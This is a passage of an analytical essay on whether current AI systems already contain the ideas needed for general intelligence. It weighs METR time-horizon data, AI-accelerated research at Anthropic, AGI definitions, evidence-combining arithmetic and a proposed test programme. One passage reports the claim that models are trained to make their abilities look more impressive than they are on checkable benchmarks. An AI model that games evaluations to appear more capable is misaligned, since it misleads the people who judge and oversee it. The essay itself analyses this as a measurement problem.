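It follows that AI systems will eventually succeed at tasks that are as novel as any that people can do.

Benson-Tilsen complains that people who make this argument usually leave parts of it unstated and never justify the third premise. The first premise is plainly true. The second has become easier to defend since 2025, because of GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture. Whether the third is true depends on what has been causing the improvement.

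Even if all three are true, the conclusion is about future systems. To conclude that *present* systems contain the ideas, we must also assume that developers will reach general intelligence by using more of what these systems already have.

Demski expects progress to continue mainly because AI companies changed their methods when simply building larger models no longer helped enough. They added training on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024, or about one big change every two years. That is a good reason to expect better systems in 2028, but if progress keeps depending on new methods, today's systems may lack whatever the next one supplies. Someone who thinks the ideas are already present could reply that reinforcement learning is decades old, so the companies were only applying a known idea. But a system trained purely to predict text still didn't contain that idea, even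 if researchers already knew it.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of the trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it would complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. The model is usually several times faster than the expert.

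METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays experienced professionals to do the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly the form

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the system should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

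| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from the table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20% after correcting a statistical mistake.

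The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about 270-fold, or eight doublings in three years. METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on a later update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth each year.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its earlier set of tasks. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, the length at which it would fail half the time is longer than any task in the test, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. In November 2026, METR published results on new tasks, some of them much longer and more open-ended, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

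Doubling the length of a task also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI systems as tasks that take people 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. About three of the eight doublings since GPT-4 fall in this easier range, and the other five are above it, from 30 minutes to 16 hours.

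### Long tasks and checkable tasks

In a comment on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Raemon argued that language models already had basically all the tools that a moderately smart person uses to come up with new ideas. He thought they mainly lacked persistence over long periods and the habit of noticing when their own thinking had gone wrong. If he is right, METR's time horizon comes close to measuring what was missing, and models are quickly gaining it.

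Benson-Tilsen distrusts this kind of measurement because developers train AI systems mostly on quick, easily scored tasks, where success is also easiest to see. He says the systems are "specifically trained to trick your sense of how impressive they are". Benchmark tasks closely resemble these training tasks, because testers also need tasks that are quick to run and easy to score, so the training improves what the benchmarks measure.

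The effect could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that training raises a system's success rate from 20% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 20% to 30% on all others. On a benchmark in which 95% of the tasks are checkable, its success rate would rise from 20% to 87%. It would rise to only 60% in a job where half the tasks are checkable, and to 30% in a job where none are.

METR's results answer the part of this objection about task length. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Someone who knew only short routines would probably lose track of what to do next. The increase in the length of tasks that models can complete, from minutes to many hours, therefore suggests that they have gained some ability to keep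 working toward a goal over a long task. It is less clear how far that ability carried over from short tasks, because outsiders don't know how many long tasks the companies now use in training.

The results provide much less evidence about checking. The tasks behind the figures in the table are self-contained and precisely described, and a program scores them. METR acknowledges that real work is messier, and it found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. It also found that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

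The November update tested this more directly by adding tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Benson-Tilsen's argument predicts the weakness at designing evaluations, because that task requires working out what is worth measuring, which no training program can easily check.

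Figures from inside companies point in both directions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between data of this kind and forecasts based on benchmarks is growing. He says that OpenAI's horizon for 80% success rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

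He is clearly right about the level. Fitting METR's curve to the table gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours in October, far below the 16 hours or more that METR had measured in March for a model from another company. But the same calculation gives only about 50 minutes for March, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The calculation is crude because it uses two points for each month. The agents' success rate also varied a lot with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to only 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. Still, tidy benchmarks are unlikely to explain all the improvement.

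### Dams, horses and a search engine

Demski compared his position to watching water rise exponentially behind a dam. The level was under an inch for a long time and is now several feet. He worries that the dam will overflow soon, while his companion keeps saying that the top is very high and that the water isn't doing anything new.

Benson-Tilsen answered that the recent rise came from another dam upstream, whose gates someone had opened a little at first and then all the way. He said it would be a mistake to extrapolate from that rise, because the gates can't open any further. The upstream water represents what AI systems have gained by distilling human data. He added that other tributaries had their own dams, and that he didn't know how many it would take to flood the valley.

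If human data had been the only source of progress and was nearly used up in 2025, progress should have slowed afterwards. But METR's time horizon rose from 214 minutes to at least 16 hours between August 2025 and March 2026, and more of the improvement came from later stages of training and from extra computation during use. This counts against the expectation that AI progress would level off once the human data ran out. It fits Benson-Tilsen's view if reinforcement learning is one of the other sources. Demski had also replied that the gains from the first source were far from finished.

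However, the comparison with water favours Demski because water from any source raises the same level, and the dam has one height. Benson-Tilsen thinks that each new algorithmic idea adds another dimension, and that a system can improve enormously on some dimensions while staying near zero on others. Demski accepted that his graphs hold on some dimensions and fail on others, and that the failures are important. METR's results on coding and judgment seem to fit several dimensions better than one.

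Benson-Tilsen gives the example of someone who sees the number of horses pulling a carriage double from one to two to four to eight, and concludes that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become far more powerful, but only after people invented several other technologies. A graph of vehicle power could rise smoothly through all of these inventions without showing that an engine had replaced the horses.

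Demski agreed with most of this but not with what it implies for AI. The comparison with horses assumes the point in dispute, since we know that horses can't pull skyscrapers but don't know the limits of today's training methods. But it does show that we can't tell from a rising capability curve which ideas will be enough.

Benson-Tilsen's third comparison is with search engines, which suddenly let a computer produce a poem as good as Billy Collins's after a few keystrokes. This would look like an astonishing advance towards general intelligence if we didn't know that Collins wrote the poem. Benson-Tilsen uses the comparison to argue against induction on vague categories such as "has capabilities".

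Of the three comparisons, this one describes current AI least convincingly. A search engine can't return a poem that nobody has written, but AI systems now learn the rules of unpublished games and have produced at least one new mathematical proof. The comparison is still a useful warning that we can't infer much about a system's ideas from a new capability until we know how the system achieves it.

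If the performance of current systems were mostly absorbed from human work, it should have risen more slowly as new human text ran short, so its continued rise is evidence against that hypothesis. But we would expect about the same steady improvement on checkable tasks whether they contain all the necessary ideas or only some of them, so the likelihood ratio between those two hypotheses is close to 1.

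### Fixing failures one at a time

Perhaps developers don't need to know which ideas are missing. They could keep finding things that AI systems do badly and fixing them. Demski thinks this might work, and points out that people will continue to make benchmarks such as ARC-AGI that expose the models' weaknesses.

Mateusz, who attended a live debate between the two men, objected with a comparison to AI safety. People who worry about AI often say that safety needs a systematic solution, because anyone who tackles dangers one at a time will eventually miss one. By the same reasoning, Mateusz said, anyone who expects superintelligence soon should have a systematic understanding of intelligence and not just a plan for each known shortcoming.

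Demski replied that a company whose model fails a test can try again as often as it likes, whereas the first missed danger in a superintelligent system could kill everyone. He also argued that developers don't have to fix every failure themselves. They only have to improve the abilities that matter for AI research until AI systems can take over the remaining work.

The first reply answers Mateusz well but doesn't address Benson-Tilsen's objection. He expects that developers who patch each known failure will get systems that do more and more tasks but still aren't very creative. These patches don't prepare a system for unfamiliar subjects, and if developers have to collect new examples for each new subject, they are supplying the general intelligence themselves.

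Fixing failures can work if many of them share a cause. In one of Demski's examples, Claude kept getting stuck in loops while playing the video game Pokémon because it had to summarise its history so often that it couldn't detect the repetition. A longer memory would fix that and help with thousands of other tasks, just as OpenAI's memory settings helped on ARC-AGI-3. If the remaining failures have a few causes like this one, developers could remove them without a theory of intelligence. New kinds of failure should then become rarer and easier to fix, whereas the total number of tasks that systems can do would rise whether or not failures shared causes.

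### Could AI find the missing ideas?

Demski separately argues that AI could speed up research considerably without being very creative. He expects this to happen even if AI only gets better at absorbing human knowledge. He thinks a major bottleneck in AI over the past 50 years has been the failure to combine the insights of individual papers in one system. An AI that could search all existing research and turn the best of it into working code would remove that bottleneck, while people supplied the originality. He gave a 30% chance that people with such tools could create strongly superhuman AI within a few more years.

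Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI could speed up the research that leads to general intelligence, but thought it unlikely to do so by much more than a factor of two. In his view, the necessary ideas come from knowing a problem deeply and struggling with it for a long time, and most researchers never have such an idea. He didn't think giving researchers more free time would produce ten times as many. He also thought the big companies were working on other things, so even tripling their speed would matter little.

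Demski asked why AI should resemble the rarest kind of discovery. A programmer can often make an algorithm ten or a hundred times faster with several small improvements, and an engineer might improve rocket engines a few times in a career without being a genius. AI researchers can also quickly test whether an idea works.

There is now some evidence about the speed-up. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own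 successors.)

A more independent estimate followed in November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

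The estimate is fragile. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's caution that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details could help others go faster.

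Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect, saying in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, but they don't necessarily contradict its estimate. Suppose half the time in a research project goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and half on work that AI doesn't affect, such as deciding what to try. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time, so it goes about 1.85 times as fast. If finding a new algorithmic idea belongs to the half that AI doesn't affect, the pace could at most double, even if the other half took no time at all.

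METR's figure is close to the factor of two that Benson-Tilsen had named, but it doesn't test his prediction, which was about research towards general intelligence and explicitly excluded how fast companies could do their current work. METR measured progress with benchmarks of easily checked tasks, and Infobae reports METR's warning that these may exaggerate the real improvement. In McCandlish's summary, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

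A faster pace could still bring the missing ideas sooner, because better models speed up research, which produces better models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop this within a year, though it wasn't confident about that. METR also considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes forecasters who moved their predicted dates for superintelligence earlier after the assessment.

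That may be a reasonable response, but it concerns future systems. If AI is going to help people find the missing ideas, current systems don't contain them yet.

Demski's argument does depend on current systems, though to a lesser extent. Near the end of the dialogue, he conceded that a wave of AI-driven innovation might not arrive if current models have no creativity at all, depending on how one defines creativity. The models would need enough creativity to be useful to researchers who have plenty of their own.

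## What evidence would be enough

People who accept every result so far can still disagree about whether current AI systems contain the ideas needed for general intelligence, because they have different standards of proof. Some would accept human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. Others want success on tasks where a tester has controlled what the system could have copied. One stricter standard requires a system that keeps extending its own understanding, and another requires a theory that predicts which systems will be generally intelligent.

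### Broad human-level performance

The best-known case for the first standard is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It uses a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do, and concludes that current language models have it. The evidence is the models' behaviour, which is also how people judge whether others understand something, without looking inside their heads.

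Chen and colleagues propose three levels of evidence, according to Erika Johnson's account for UC San Diego. The lowest is an adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad or solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They think the best models have reached the first two levels. They add that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike design.

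Their last point is useful because it guards against standards that people would fail. But broad performance can mislead, because a system's training may have covered every test it passes. Poor performance can mislead too, since a bright twelve-year-old would fail nearly all the expert tests even though she can master unfamiliar subjects.

Chen and colleagues also consider the objection that models need far more data than children. In a passage that a reader quotes under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they answer that a chess master who needed ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who needed one year. The two are equally good at chess, but most people would bet on the faster learner if both took up Go. This matters because the argument about missing ideas concerns how a system does when it takes up something new.

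They also point out that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. In the dialogue with Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggested a more demanding comparison between the model and a person who could also do everything it can. Demski agreed that someone who knew everything a language model knows would be more than an expert in many fields. Such a person would also combine those fields in ways that the models of 2025 couldn't.

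Even people who accept the performance standard disagree about what level of performance is enough. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes a Google DeepMind scale on which a "competent" AGI must beat the median *skilled* person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. The 2025 update put current systems one level lower, at "emerging".

### The replies in *Nature*

*Nature* also published objections from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. A longer version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. It cites an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same verdict, but people became less confident when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models tended to stay confident.

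This is a good reason not to infer that models and people use the same method because they give the same answers, but it doesn't show that the models' method is less general. The small network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds numbers by representing them as rotations around circles, which no person does, and its method works for every sum of the kind it was trained on.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as equally mysterious. He argues that engineers built the models and know they work by statistical optimisation of the next token, which he thinks explains their behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. To establish artificial general intelligence, he writes, one would need behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

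No computer program could meet that condition, because its code and weights always account for its behaviour. A complete neuroscience might do the same for people, and nobody would conclude from it that people aren't intelligent. "Optimising token prediction" also describes what training rewards, not what the network learned. Describing Nanda's network as "trained to give correct sums" is similarly accurate but leaves out the algorithm.

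The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the point in the comments at Daily Nous. A glance is normally enough to tell that something in a grocery store is fruit. If you learned that many people had spent years making convincing imitations, and that the shop might stock them, a glance would no longer be enough. Maudlin says that taking this kind of information into account when judging machines is the proper use of all the available evidence, not a bias against them. His argument weakens the inference from behaviour but doesn't settle what the models contain. He also says that language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent.

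### Scoring ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measurement to replace this kind of argument. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It lists ten abilities based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI.

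| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores on individual abilities are more useful than the total. Twelve of the 30 points that separate the models come from handling images and sound (ten from the two sensory abilities and two from working memory). The scale could deduct up to 14 points from a blind person, ten for vision and four for visual working memory, but only ten from someone who can't form any lasting memories. The memory loss matters much more than blindness to whether a system can master new domains.

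Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable and that a total can hide a critical failure, as with a system that scores 90% but can't store memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also objects to the equal weights and to testing each system only once. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the use of an average because it lets exceptional ability in one area make up for having none in another. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give both models zero.

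Results also depend heavily on the choice of tests. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" credited GPT-4 with solving novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, scored the same model zero for on-the-spot reasoning.

In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so current models have no official score. A current model would probably score higher than GPT-5. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, which means working out unstated rules from feedback, and GPT-6 Astra has since done something very similar in the ARC-AGI-3 games. In the argument about missing ideas, general intelligence means something close to adaptation, but adaptation counts for only one point in 100.

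Neither the *Nature* article nor the ten-ability score measures algorithmic ideas. Chen and colleagues deliberately judge by performance alone. In Johnson's account, their co-author Leon Bergen says that researchers don't understand why language models succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues come closer to measuring ideas, because they look for weaknesses that other strengths conceal. For example, developers make up for missing long-term memory by giving a model huge amounts of text to read each time. The score of zero for memory storage therefore suggests that something is missing, and Hendrycks and colleagues propose a component that keeps adjusting the weights as the model gains experience. But abilities and ideas don't correspond one to one. One missing idea could lower five scores, and a model could get full marks in mathematics by using several narrow methods.

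### Controls on what the system could have copied

The second standard is to check, for each task, how else the system could have succeeded. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a network that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. Photographs of malignant lesions more often had a ruler in them, and the network had partly learned to detect the ruler. *Jagged Intelligence* recommends control experiments like those psychologists use with babies and animals, who can't explain how they reached an answer either. It also warns that exams designed for people rely on the candidate not having memorized much of the internet.

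A tester can write new problems after training has ended, or go further and control the training itself by removing a concept or cutting the data by a factor of 300. Success would show that the system produced the answer without the sources the tester removed. This comes much closer to showing that the system contains the underlying idea than a high score on a public exam does.

But a control can only rule out explanations that somebody has thought of, and the researchers who trained the lesion network did not initially notice the rulers. A system can also succeed under perfect controls by using a narrow method. For example, Nanda's network learned to add without being shown how, but it can't do anything else.

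Controls can also make a system look worse than it is. A model trained only on old books may fail to derive relativity just because the model is weak. Similarly, a person who was never taught mathematics would fail an olympiad problem but could still learn the subject.

### A system that keeps going

Suppose an AI system spent two years on a subject with hardly any literature, choosing its own problems and forming concepts each month that made the next month's work easier. Suppose also that specialists who visited once a year had to learn those concepts before they could follow its results. This would satisfy the third standard and would be the most direct evidence, because the system would be doing what general intelligence is supposed to do.

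People who stop watching a research system too early could still be misled, because it might make progress for a while and then stop once it has used up the combinations that its starting concepts allow. People might also be supplying more of the direction than they realise, by restarting the system when it gets stuck or dropping its dull projects. And a system that did keep going might have discovered a missing idea on the way, in which case the original system could acquire the idea but didn't contain it.

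A system can also fall short for reasons unrelated to its ideas. Its owner may decide that two years of computation cost too much, or stop it because it has become dangerous. This standard is a poor guide to safety precautions, because the proof would arrive at the same time as what people wanted to be warned about. In the comments on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen says a catastrophe might come before anyone sees even the jumps in learning efficiency he would expect near general intelligence.

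### A theory that predicts which systems will work

Engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand before anyone builds it. A comparable theory of intelligence would list the ideas a system needs and explain how to check for them. Someone could then examine a model's design and weights and predict whether it can master new domains. Of the four standards, only this one directly addresses the claim that current systems contain *all* the necessary ideas.

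Nobody has such a theory, but people have proposed parts of one. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) sets out structural requirements and argues that rising benchmark scores don't show that a system meets them, because the benchmarks don't test the full set. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible. It rejects the objection that a computer can in principle do anything a brain does. It also says that recent audits seriously undermine the evidence from benchmarks.

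A theory of what general intelligence requires may include something that people happen to have but intelligence doesn't need, and so rule out a machine that would have worked. It may also leave out a real requirement that nobody has noticed because every human meets it. Both mistakes are easy to make when humans are the only agreed example.

The way to test such a theory is to use it to rank systems before anyone measures them. When Altabaa and colleagues tried this with seven theories of what transformers can do, predictions that a task would be hard were far more reliable than predictions that it would be easy. A theory of general intelligence may likewise be better at identifying systems that will fail than those that will succeed.

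Insisting on a theory of general intelligence would also be unreasonable. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for over a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of thermodynamics in 1824. People might similarly build a general intelligence long before they understand it.

### Should skeptics have to make predictions?

In a 2025 comment on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Ryan Greenblatt told Benson-Tilsen that he could persuade people who expect general intelligence soon by describing things that a general intelligence could do but AI won't do soon. The descriptions should be precise enough for someone to judge. Benson-Tilsen gave his three predictions, which were about original mathematical concepts, insightful science, and matching the language models of the day with 300 times less training data.

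He answered reluctantly, because he thinks this is a bad way to settle the matter. A task that makes a good bet is usually short, clear and measurable, like the tasks that developers train AI on. So a skeptic who must name one has to pick from the area where AI is improving fastest and success is least revealing. The skeptic also has to guess which tasks will turn out to be well represented in the training data or easy to do without creativity. If he guesses wrong, people will accuse him of moving the goalposts.

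An exchange from 2023 supports him. Adele Lopez asked whether he would be surprised by a language model that could learn new concepts from a few examples and reason with them. Benson-Tilsen replied that a model could probably learn the concept "red and smaller than a microwave" and draw correct conclusions from it. He said this would fit her description but wouldn't impress him much, because the concept only combines familiar ones.

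Benson-Tilsen adds that people constantly rely on judgements they couldn't turn into a bet, such as whether a defendant intended to kill. He thinks he should be able to say that people can tell these systems don't understand things, and to discuss that claim.

Greenblatt is right that the claim needs observable consequences. After talking to a model, some people find it obvious that it understands, and others find it obvious that it doesn't. If neither group says what it expects to see next year, no result can change anyone's mind.

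The courtroom example also supports Greenblatt's position more than Benson-Tilsen's. Jurors judge intent without a formula, but the court decides beforehand who will judge, what evidence they may hear and how sure they must be. A prediction can be judged the same way. For example, five mathematicians could rate the usefulness of concepts from people and AI systems without knowing the source of each. Their ratings would be judgeable in Greenblatt's sense, even though no training program could calculate them automatically.

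Ben Pace proposed something like this in 2023. He suggested that, on Benson-Tilsen's view, language models would not within three years produce any new concept that caught on in an existing field, for example by reaching a tenth of its practitioners or appearing in a widely cited paper. Benson-Tilsen roughly agreed, though he allowed for cases where a model "kinda helped". The three years ended in 2026. The abstractions in the disproof of Erdős's conjecture are an obvious candidate, but the disproof appeared in May, too recently to know how many mathematicians would adopt them.

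Without an agreed standard, both sides can choose one after seeing the result. On 6 September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that AGI had arrived but did not define it. Marcus objected to that. But according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Marcus, who had helped write the ten-ability definition, then used ten requirements from a bet of his, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

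### Combining several results

No single result is likely to be decisive, so people combine several. Suppose a system passes three tests, with likelihood ratios of 3, 4 and 5 in favour of the ideas being present. Multiplying the ratios gives 60. Someone who began at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would reach odds of 60 to 9, which is about 87%.

But multiplying is only correct if the results are independent *given each hypothesis*. Among systems that contain the ideas, passing one test must not make passing another more likely, and the same must hold among systems that lack them. The condition fails when the same cause helps systems pass both tests.

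Leaked training data is one such cause. Imagine 10,000 systems that have the ideas and 10,000 that don't. In each group, 1,500 systems have trained on leaked material from all three tests and therefore pass all three. The numbers below are invented, and the number of systems in each group that pass each test includes these 1,500.

| | With the ideas | Without the ideas | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
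| Pass the first test | 9,000 | 3,000 | 3 |
| Pass the second test | 9,000 | 2,250 | 4 |
| Pass the third test | 9,000 | 1,800 | 5 |
| Pass all three, if results were independent | 7,290 | about 122 | 60 |
| Pass all three, given the leak | about 7,339 | about 1,505 | about 4.9 |

Of the 1,505 systems that pass all three tests without having the ideas, 1,500 pass because of the leak. Passing all three is therefore slightly weaker evidence than a pass on the third test would be by itself, and someone who started with a 10% probability that a system has the ideas should raise it only to about 35%.

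Suppose an investigator proves that a system never saw the leaked material. Of the 8,500 such systems in each group, about 5,839 with the ideas pass all three tests, compared with about five without them. The ratio is now 1,250, provided that nothing else connects the results. Investigating the leak is therefore far more useful than adding a fourth test with the same problem.

Progress on FrontierMath, coding benchmarks and METR's earlier tasks may all come partly from training on problems that a program can check. Three impressive scores of this kind should together count for much less than they would if they were independent. Failures can also share a cause. If a harness deletes the model's memory after every move, ten failed games are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

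### A test programme

A programme that combined the second and third standards could answer both Greenblatt and Benson-Tilsen. It might work as follows, though the exact numbers matter less than fixing them beforehand:

1. An AI company gives an independent organisation a frozen copy of its model and harness and agrees on a budget for computation. The tests run on the organisation's own machines, so the company never receives the questions.
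2. Only then do specialists build 12 simulated worlds. One has a physics with a conserved quantity unlike any in ours, another a language with a kind of grammar that no human language uses, and another an ecology with strange life cycles. They differ in format as much as possible, so that practice at one kind of puzzle helps little.
3. The model and 20 educated adults study each world for six weeks. They may keep notes, write programs and run a limited number of experiments. Nobody tells them which quantities or concepts matter.
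4. Each world has 50 tasks that build on one another. Halfway through, the designers change a rule so that part of what the learners know is wrong. A month after the last task, everyone takes a short test on what they have retained.
5. Every learner writes a two-page guide to the world. New volunteers each read one guide, without knowing who wrote it, and then try the tasks. A good new concept should help its readers learn faster, so nobody has to argue about whether it is interesting.
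6. An older model, such as LLaMa-3.1-405B, and a small model trained specially on simulated worlds take the same tests. If either does well, the tests are too easy.

The organisation should also record every step. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a useful procedure. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, then used AI tools to compare it with the models' recorded reasoning and find where the models went wrong. Researchers with access to the weights could add causal tests of whether the model uses the same mechanisms in different worlds.

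Before the tests begin, people on each side write down how likely they think each outcome is under each hypothesis. The table below shows one imaginary participant's estimates, where "success" means doing at least as well as the median person on the tasks, the retention test and the guide.

| Outcome | Ideas present | Some ideas present | Mostly absorbed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in at least ten worlds, with later tasks needing fewer examples | 60% | 10% | 1% |
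| Success in some kinds of world and repeated failure in others | 30% | 70% | 19% |
| Little progress in nearly all worlds | 10% | 20% | 80% |

If she started with equal probability on each hypothesis, the first outcome would raise her confidence that the ideas are present from a third to about 85%. The second would lower it to about 25% and make the some-ideas hypothesis the most likely. She treats the 12 worlds as one result instead of multiplying 12 likelihood ratios, because the worlds share designers, a harness and a budget.

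Even the first outcome wouldn't prove the claim. Six weeks is far longer than the ten minutes most people spent on an ARC-AGI-3 game, but much shorter than the years people spend mastering a science. Someone who thinks the missing idea matters only over years should put a figure above 10% in the middle column before the results arrive.

### Why failure wouldn't prove that the ideas are absent

After the third outcome, the imaginary participant would still put the probability that the ideas are present at about 9%, because a system can contain an idea and yet fail. Nanda's network, for example, had formed most of its general method for addition while it was still failing on unseen sums.

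A system can also contain an idea but fail because of the test's conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI stopped the harness from deleting its reasoning. A model may also be too small to use a good method on a large problem, just as a person who understands long division can't divide two 40-digit numbers in her head. Or the idea may be in the training procedure. A frozen model in step 1 can't learn by gradient descent during the test, although its developer could have continued training it on each new world.

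A believer could keep offering explanations like these indefinitely, so the programme should also specify the follow-up tests in advance. After a failure, the organisation could repeat the test in new worlds with ten times the computation, then with a different memory system, and then with further training on the model's own experience. None of these changes gives the model information about what to look for in a new world. Success after either of the first two would therefore suggest that the original failure came from the test conditions or a lack of resources. Success after further training would show that the developer's training procedure supplied an idea that the frozen model could not use by itself.

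Suppose the participant thinks that, after a first failure, a model with the ideas would pass the follow-ups 60% of the time and a model without them 5% of the time. If the model fails again, her probability that it has the ideas falls from 9% to about 4%. To reach zero, she would have to know which idea was missing and show that the model lacked it.
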